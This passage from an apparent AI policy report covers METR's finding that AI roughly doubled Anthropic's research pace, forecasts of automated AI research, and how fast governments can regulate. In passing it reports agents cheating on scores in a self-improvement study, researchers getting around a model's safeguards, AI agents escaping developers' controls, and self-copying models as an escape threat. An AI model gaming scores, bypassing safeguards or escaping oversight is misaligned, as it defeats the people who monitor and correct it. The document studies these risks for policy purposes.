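That interval leaves out uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Under other reasonable choices, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no change, to 2.9. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, so part of the later rise is only a correction. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores less trustworthy. METR's overall judgement is still "around twice", but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

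*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic's released models alone could instead show a single jump with the Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding more of the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single jump a poor fit. The distinction matters for prediction because a steeper trend is more likely than a one-off jump to continue into the next year.

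Progress was already fast during the comparison period. Ho and colleagues had found that leading models improved 1.95 times as quickly after April 2024 as before it. Multiplying the two results would put Anthropic's recent pace at nearly four times the pace before April 2024, but this is only a rough estimate because the two analyses cover different models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other factors probably mattered more when the pace first picked up in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if AI caused 80% of the increase in a doubled pace, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR also reports that AI cannot yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic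 researchers described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been redacted. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for future models and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

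Outsiders can therefore read METR's conclusions about the cause of the acceleration but not most of the reasons for them. METR says that even researchers at both organisations remain uncertain about how to combine the redacted material, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

Bot Mutiny describes other limits on the process. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

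### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety commitments, includes a warning threshold for automated AI research. The company can revise this threshold, and its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists an updated version among recent changes to the policy.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the current wording of Anthropic's threshold. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would meet it. So would an observed or expected doubling in the pace of improvement, with one year bringing two years' worth of progress at the baseline rate. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the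 doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In its August public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the confidential version as less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

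METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR still found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

Within days, on 2 November, Anthropic changed its position, amending the prospectus for its planned share sale to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, based on METR's findings, Anthropic had already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, whose lifetime anchor for AGI appeared earlier in this report, now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted material.

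On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had published a document saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the document covered only that model, while the investor filing was about where the research is heading. Zinner notes, however, that Anthropic named no models in the filing and did not say how large the predicted acceleration would be or when it would happen.

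The dispute over July was about how to interpret data that an outside evaluator could examine, whereas the November decision rests on forecasts that the public cannot see. Anthropic also admitted in the prospectus that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred. A government with less access to the company's records would probably notice even later.

### How much faster do researchers work?

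Companies' published figures for AI's contribution vary widely because they measure different things. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. That share doesn't measure how much faster the research went. If it were a share of working time, Claude's part took no time, and people did the rest no faster than before, research would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Any larger gain would have to come from help with the remaining work. OpenAI's automated "research intern" is a milestone, which is even less informative about the overall pace.

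Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Tom's Hardware highlights two further results. On the hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

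Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, tried to estimate how much research output the eightfold figure represents. Assuming that a line of code was still as useful as before 2025, he found that, under several standard economic models, coding agents alone would have more than doubled what a researcher could accomplish. Others at METR disagree.

Cotra worked backward, asking how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. Effective compute grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If each had supplied half of that growth and training compute kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If algorithms had supplied two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and its cause.

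Researchers also need chips for experiments. She assumes that labour and experiments are equally important and that progress rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain in algorithmic progress requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution must keep growing to hold the new pace. Her final guess is about tenfold, meaning that each researcher does ten days' work in one day, which helps more than hiring ten times as many people.

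| What became faster or larger | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code produced per engineer at Anthropic | 8 | Company records |
| A researcher's output, from coding agents alone | More than 2 | Kwa's calculation |
| Researchers' working speed | About 10 | Cotra's inference from METR's result |
| Researchers' working speed | About 12 | Informal reports from Anthropic staff, cited by Cotra |
| Rise in Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | METR's measurement |

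The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra's figure depends on squaring an uncertain number and staff reports are a weak check on it. Her calculation also bears on whether a shortage of chips for experiments would hold back AI-run research. If labour were a very poor substitute for experiments, even unlimited labour could not have produced a two- to threefold gain in algorithmic progress. METR's central estimate, if correct, suggests that research has not yet reached this limit. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details.

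### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

A company can double its pace without reaching self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic's training compute and staff kept growing during the period METR studied, so its faster pace may still depend on that growth.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI research productivity rises with each point of AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their model, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each point adds at least 15%. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, which is considerably short of that threshold. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity, compared with a fourfold gain at 15%.

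Cunningham and colleagues also found ample evidence that the 9% has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The estimate is a rough calculation based on engineers' reported gains from AI. If engineers overstate those gains, the true return is lower and the threshold is further off. The 15% also depends on the model, and could change with better data on algorithmic progress inside companies. The researchers ask companies to publish that data, as well as how they divide research spending and what share of technical advances AI produces.

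### An agent that rewrites its own code

Company-wide figures mix the effect of AI with the effects of everything else that changed. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a small version of the feedback loop under controlled conditions. They studied a research agent, which is a language model plus the surrounding code that determines what it tries, what it remembers and how it checks its results.

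In one system, an agent proposed changes to the code of another agent. The altered agent then worked on a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and agent design with a fixed budget. The system kept a change only if the altered agent's solutions scored higher than those of the best earlier version on data the agent had not seen. Since every version had the same budget, a higher score meant more progress per dollar.

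Over eight days, the system tried 99 changes and kept seven, and the agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A human-built agent, developed over two years at the company Weco AI, scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat the human-built agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting. On a separate set of tasks, the share of attempts in which the agent cheated, by raising its visible score without a real improvement, fell from 55% to 32%. The human-built agent cheated in 39% of attempts. Two repeat runs also improved the agent, but kept only two and four changes.

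This is good evidence that AI can automate one part of AI research, but much weaker evidence of a loop that speeds itself up. The language models stayed the same throughout, and the human-built agent, not the improved one, proposed every change in the main run. When Srikanth and colleagues later had one of the new agents propose changes, it found further improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was better at finding them than the human-built agent.

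The gains also became rarer. Two of the seven accepted changes came within the first six steps, and the other five took another 79 steps. That fits Ord's expectation that loops confined to the software around a model will soon run short of useful changes, though seven successes in one run are too few to establish a pattern.

### Reasons for doubt

METR's result concerns well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on many of its benchmarks. People may also reject work that scores well on a benchmark. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, a collection of informal research updates, examined code that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a standard software test. Project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed.

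Discoveries are a better guide than test scores to whether research has sped up. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Such records avoid some of the problems of benchmarks, but discoveries may become public months after they are made, companies keep many algorithmic advances secret, and a simple count gives a minor result the same weight as a major one. The mathematical proofs that AI helped to produce between September and November 2026 came too late for the study. They show that AI can now contribute to very difficult mathematics, but they do not measure the pace of AI research.

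Revenue may be a broader measure, since customers pay for useful work. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share of the total would have sped up overall growth even if neither company's own growth had sped up.

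Staff surveys are especially weak evidence. When Anthropic published a survey suggesting that Mythos had made its employees four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to define the claim more precisely and say whether it believed it, and proposed that a third party run the surveys. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey, from Anthropic's February risk report, for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". The company used that survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low, so weak surveys can understate AI's effect on research as well as overstate it.

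Anthropic's financial interest could also lead it to either overstate or understate the acceleration. Tom's Hardware notes that the company published its unaudited coding figures days after filing to go public, when evidence of rapid progress could attract investors. But a company may also want to avoid the scrutiny that comes with crossing a safety threshold, and METR thought the public version of the August report understated the acceleration.

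METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Their surprise makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its finding. The doubts are more about the size of the acceleration, and how far it extends beyond tasks with clear answers, than about whether it exists. They also leave open whether other companies have sped up as much.

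### Forecasts of arrival and speed

Some forecasts give a date for AGI or automated research, while others estimate how fast progress would be afterwards. Thomas Kwa's forecast, made in February 2026, is of the first kind. In his simple model, listed in METR's *Notes*, AI automates 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

After METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, every author thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Before the update, none of them had put the odds of its arriving before 2029 above 50%.

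That forecast is about when AI research will be automated, which may happen before AGI. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Although both forecasts are about arrival dates, together they imply that the authors see a substantial chance of superintelligence arriving less than a year after an automated researcher.

The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026). This is also a forecast of when a capability will arrive, as is an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that Mowshowitz quotes. Todd extended Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

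Cotra is more concerned with speed. Her "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year, but it assumes that the feedback keeps compounding. Only two months earlier, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself.

In the pilot survey *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) how automating AI research might affect the pace of progress and what would follow for society. METR conducted the survey more than a year before its work at Anthropic. At the time, it thought AI agents might match people on months-long research projects "in under a decade".

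The new forecasts are not fully independent of one another. The AI Futures Project's main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, and Cotra's extrapolation starts from METR's assessment of Anthropic. If METR has overestimated the acceleration or AI's share of it, several of these forecasts could be too early for the same reason.

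## How quickly can governments respond?

Some of the forecasters who revised their dates in November 2026 think superintelligence could arrive less than a year after an automated AI researcher. Whether a government could act in that time depends on its response time. An effective rule usually requires six stages:

1. Officials notice the problem.
2. Enough people with power agree that it needs a rule.
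3. Somebody drafts the text.
4. A legislature passes it, or a minister or agency issues it.
5. The government finds staff, sets up an agency if it needs one, and settles the technical standards.
6. The agency starts to enforce the rule.

A rule can be in force before the agency is ready, in which case companies have duties that nobody can check.

Governments rarely record when they first noticed a problem, so most of the periods below start at the first formal step, such as the publication of a bill. These periods understate the true response time because they leave out the time taken to notice the problem and much of the debate about it.

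### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed an AI law on 21 April 2021, 14 months after publishing a discussion paper on the subject. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, later added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Negotiators settled the text in December 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The EU published the law on 12 July 2024, and its rules apply in stages.

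| Date | What starts to apply | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI | 3 years 9 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 4 years 3 months |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for developers of general-purpose models | 5 years 3 months |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring | 6 years 7 months |
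| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that other EU laws regulate | 7 years 3 months |

The late chapter on general-purpose models is a second measure of the EU's speed. Its duties for developers began two years and eight months after ChatGPT made such models a public issue in November 2022. Legislators could add the chapter to a bill they already had before them, and would probably have needed longer without one.

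The last two dates in the table are postponements. The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, but companies needed technical standards to show that they complied. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to delay the rules. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) announced Parliament's approval on 16 June 2026. The Council gave its final approval by 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), five weeks before the first set of rules would have applied. The first of the standards appeared in October 2026, and most of the others are still unfinished.

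Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the changes only gave Brussels more time. In her view, five years of preparation did not produce a workable rule.

The postponement took about seven months to pass. The EU can legislate within a year when the change is narrow and a fixed date forces a decision.

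### California and New York

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a safety bill covering developers of the largest AI models. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, in January 2025 and expanded it in July, after the experts had reported. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

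SB 53 took effect just under 12 months after its introduction, but nearly 23 months after the introduction of SB 1047. The longer figure is the better measure of response time, because legislators had already done much of the work of defining the problem and finding out what the governor would accept through the earlier bill.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after its introduction.

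Congress has been slower than either state. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress write state laws such as these into federal law and then bar states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Later that summer, members of Congress were still only introducing bills on the most advanced models.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

International rules take longer still. In November 2013, the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes the resulting four-day informal meeting in May 2014, after which the chair was to report on the discussion. UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* lists two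 more informal meetings before the members set up a formal group of government experts in 2016.

On 21 November 2026, the members told that group to develop an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. They will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus among its 128 members, so opposition from the United States and Russia was enough to block negotiations on a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to such negotiations.

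Even a binding text would not take effect at once. The convention's most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions, was adopted in 2003 and came into force three years later. A similar delay would mean the first binding rules on autonomous weapons took effect in 2031, 18 years after governments decided to start talks.

Governments have spent most of that time trying to agree that a new rule is needed. Governments willing to proceed without the major powers can move faster. In October 1996, Canada invited other countries to negotiate a ban on landmines outside the convention, and 122 governments signed one in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on advanced AI without the United States and China would not cover the countries where most of the leading developers work.

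### Three days in June

The US government acted much faster in June 2026 because it used a power it already had. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave a smaller group access to a more powerful model, Mythos 5. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive technology, to bar all foreign nationals from using either model.

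Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm and covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations the government had approved.

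The order was quick, but it took a product away from a very large number of people for 19 days, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) traces that concern to researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to discover software flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but outsiders had no government evidence to check the claim against.

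Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the action on similar grounds, calling it "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Axios' *AI+ Government* described a wider pattern of company-by-company interventions without clear rules, which left the industry very uncertain about what the government would allow.

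### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

Ten days before the Commerce Department acted, President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber tasks, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models the order covers. Within the same 60 days, officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

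The order grew out of Anthropic's announcement in April that an earlier Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, so the government took about two months to respond. Most of the delay seems to have been political. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found that the May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days of access. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

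Officials finished the framework in early August, close to the deadline. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it requires secure storage for the models and detailed records of who uses them, and it divides the review among several officials instead of giving it to one agency. The White House did not plan to publish the framework.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication *Lawfare*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The framework was still secret in October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

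In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, Conner argues that the export controls showed every developer what might happen if it refused a request, though no single step created a licence. Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received approval for a broad launch around 8 July.

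Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that a president could use the same power to reward allies or punish critics. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* also treats review before release as reasonable in principle, but warns that an improvised process could become permanent without public input.

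A formal licensing system would need a basis in statute, as Just Security points out. If no existing law provides one, Congress would have to pass a new law, which is slower.

### An emergency law in six days

Legislatures can also act quickly. The United Kingdom confirmed its first cases of Covid-19 on 31 January 2020. Ministers introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March, and it became law on 25 March. The Act was more than 300 pages long. They could move this fast partly because, after an exercise in 2016, officials had drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic.

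Police then had to apply a law that was only days old. In May, the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first charges and found that all 44 brought under the Act were wrong. Police had used a power over potentially infectious people without evidence that those charged might be infectious. The review also found that 12 of the 187 charges under the lockdown regulations for England and Wales, which ministers had issued on 26 March using existing public health law, were wrong. The regulations were just as new, so haste alone does not explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that the Act's power was harder to understand and fitted few of the situations police met.

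Agreement was also easy during the pandemic because deaths were rising, other countries had already locked down, and few legislators doubted that they had to act. An advance in AI research might produce no visible harm until much later.

### Response times and transition times

The table compares these cases with three possible transition times. "Yes" means the measure would have taken effect before the transition ended, if the transition had begun at the event in the second column.

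| Response | Measured from | Time to take effect | 3 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on two models | Release of Fable 5 | 3 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK Coronavirus Act | First confirmed UK cases | 8 weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US early-access framework (voluntary) | Mythos announcement | 4 months | No | Yes | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Introduction | 22 months | No | No | Yes |
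| California's SB 53 | Introduction of SB 1047 | 23 months | No | No | Yes |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Commission proposal | 4 years 3 months | No | No | Yes |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Commission proposal | 6 years 7 months to 7 years 3 months | No | No | No |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Decision to hold talks | Over 13 years, with no rule yet | No | No | No |

New AI statutes have taken about two to seven years, while a measure under an existing power took effect in days. None of the AI statutes responded to an emergency, so a legislature might act faster in one. The Coronavirus Act suggests that a few weeks can be enough if a draft is ready and nearly everyone agrees.

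Existing powers have a different weakness, which is that they were created for other purposes. Export controls restrict foreigners' access to technology. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign staff, but its terms would have allowed American employees to keep using Mythos 5 to build its successor.

### When the decisive work happens inside a company

Governments cannot respond to the transition until they know it has begun. If the transition takes 12 months and officials learn of it after four, they have eight months left to act. If it takes three months, the same delay means they learn of it only after it is over.

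In June 2026, the warning came from researchers at another company, not from the government. They were testing a model that Anthropic was about to sell or had just released. Nobody outside Anthropic could have tested a model the company kept to itself. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, calls such undisclosed models a loophole in national security policy because they are more capable than the public ones. CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington, describes the government as "playing catch-up" with a handful of companies that hold most of the technical expertise.

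The executive order would do little to close this gap. Its 30-day access period comes before a release to trusted partners, so it would not apply to a model that a company never releases outside the company. Developers may ask the government to assess a model still under development, but they do not have to. The classified test also measures cyber capabilities, so a model that was exceptional at AI research but ordinary at hacking might not count as covered.

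California's law goes further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. An advance made just after one report could therefore go unmentioned until a three-month transition was over. The state would also depend on the developer's own judgement, and Anthropic was late to notice one acceleration in its own research.

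Governments could get earlier warning if their staff were stationed inside AI companies or had continuous access to the companies' records. After several AI agents escaped their developers' controls in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said voluntary reports had proved insufficient. Arnold called for mandatory incident reports, more visibility into companies' internal use of AI, and response powers that are in place before the next major incident.

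Even with access, governments would need time to notice a breakthrough. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, although the company cooperated. In a three-month transition, an investigation that long would leave about two weeks for all the other stages combined.

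## Does speed justify regulating before the breakthrough?

New AI laws have taken about two to seven years to come into force. Some forecasters expect AI to go from automating AI research to surpassing the best people at almost everything in less than one. The obvious conclusion is that governments should write the rules now, but it follows only if four things are true:

1. The transition time may be shorter than the response time.
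2. Governments could not undo some of the harm afterwards.
3. Rules written now would fit the eventual technology well enough to prevent some of that harm.
4. The benefit is worth the cost of having rules early, including the cost of getting them wrong.

Evidence of fast progress supports only the first premise. Someone who accepts that premise could still prefer to wait because the harm looks repairable, nobody knows what rules to write, or a bad rule would be hard to remove.

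### Could the transition outrun the law?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To show what this would mean for governments, it describes the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. In that scenario, the Manhattan Project starts three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

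If technology advanced ten times faster, people's thinking would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to technology advancing at its normal pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Ten years is still longer than most response times for AI laws. But in MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, many problems arrive at once, including new weapons, AI-assisted dictatorship and the legal status of digital minds. A legislature that needs four years for each law might handle one of these and fall behind on the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to help solve some of these problems, but they think other solutions, such as agreements to share power, will work only if people begin working on them before the acceleration.

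Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect much slower change, a view they set out in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". Before a new capability changes the economy, companies have to build products around it, reorganise their work and deal with existing regulation. A follow-up essay from the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, cites ordinary economic growth and US unemployment below 5% as signs that change is gradual. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread.

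Both sides could be partly right, because slow adoption gives governments more time for some problems than for others. It delays job losses in hospitals and law firms, but Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. An AI company that uses its own model for research doesn't have to wait either. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, a change that needed no adoption by the wider economy. The first premise is therefore plausible for harms that begin with attackers or developers, even if the economy changes slowly.

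### Which losses would be permanent?

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks whether governments that later decided to restrain AI development would still be able to. His argument rests on option value, the idea that a choice can be worth keeping open even for someone who doesn't expect to use it, if they are unsure and keeping it open requires little sacrifice.

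To test what could close this option, Barnett starts from a particular plan for restraint. Governments would ban training runs above a compute threshold and gather AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also limit research that weakened the threshold, and inspect one another's compliance. He then lists 15 developments that would make the plan harder to carry out. He considers four reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and a refusal by states to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places nobody tracks. The other five would be almost impossible to reverse:

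- continued progress in algorithms
- a new, far more efficient learning method
- the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of a model that can copy itself and obtain computers without human help

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help build a model that could, or do either after modification. Creating one is hard to undo because training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the result takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training leaves copies on many machines. A government could order a company to delete the model, but nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Once such a model exists, preventing its use would mean monitoring everyone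 who might be able to run it.

There would also be no clear warning. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. Barnett concludes that governments should act early because they may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it.

Barnett's technical case for irreversibility is convincing, particularly on the difficulty of proving deletion. Turning it into policy is harder, because keeping one option open can close another. Barnett wants AI chips kept in a small number of large data centres, fewer direct sales to small buyers, and chip manufacturing that stays concentrated. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about a different permanent loss, that a small group could use AI to take lasting control. They want data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries, with many parties able to use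 the best AI. Governments could partly reconcile these aims by monitoring data centres in several countries, but a policy that makes AI easier to restrain also gives more power to whoever enforces it.

Barnett says his early measures would cost relatively little, but he doesn't estimate how much. He is comparing them with a halt to AI development, which would cost far more than almost any other measure.

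### Can anyone write the right rule in advance?

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now called Collingridge's dilemma. He advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct, because he thought better prediction was unlikely to solve the problem.

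The "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is closely related, but puts more emphasis on how slowly evidence arrives. A United Nations panel similarly warned in July 2026 that governments that wait for clear evidence could miss their chance to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

Technical change can weaken a rule, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives compute thresholds as an example. Several governments used thresholds on training compute to decide which models need extra safeguards. Developers then found that a model could perform better by using more compute when it answers, which these thresholds do not count.

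In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared regulating AI research in advance to regulating jet airliners in 1925, before they existed. He wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone. The analogy is fair for detailed rules, because nobody in 1925 could have written a useful standard for jet engines. But a government could have required airlines to report crashes, and that rule would have worked for jets too.

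Even people who want precautions have trouble saying what they should be. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), AI researcher Vincent Conitzer describes an October 2026 event run by the safety non-profit FAR.AI, where his working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to making sure an AI system would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

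Conitzer thinks the members were imagining different outcomes. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI, which would mostly act through computers. Others imagined AI that ran factories and robots but still reasoned in ways people could follow, or AI whose thinking was beyond human understanding. A rule that suits one of these futures might be useless in another, which is good evidence that detailed safety requirements written now would often not suit the AI that is eventually built.

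### Demands for evidence

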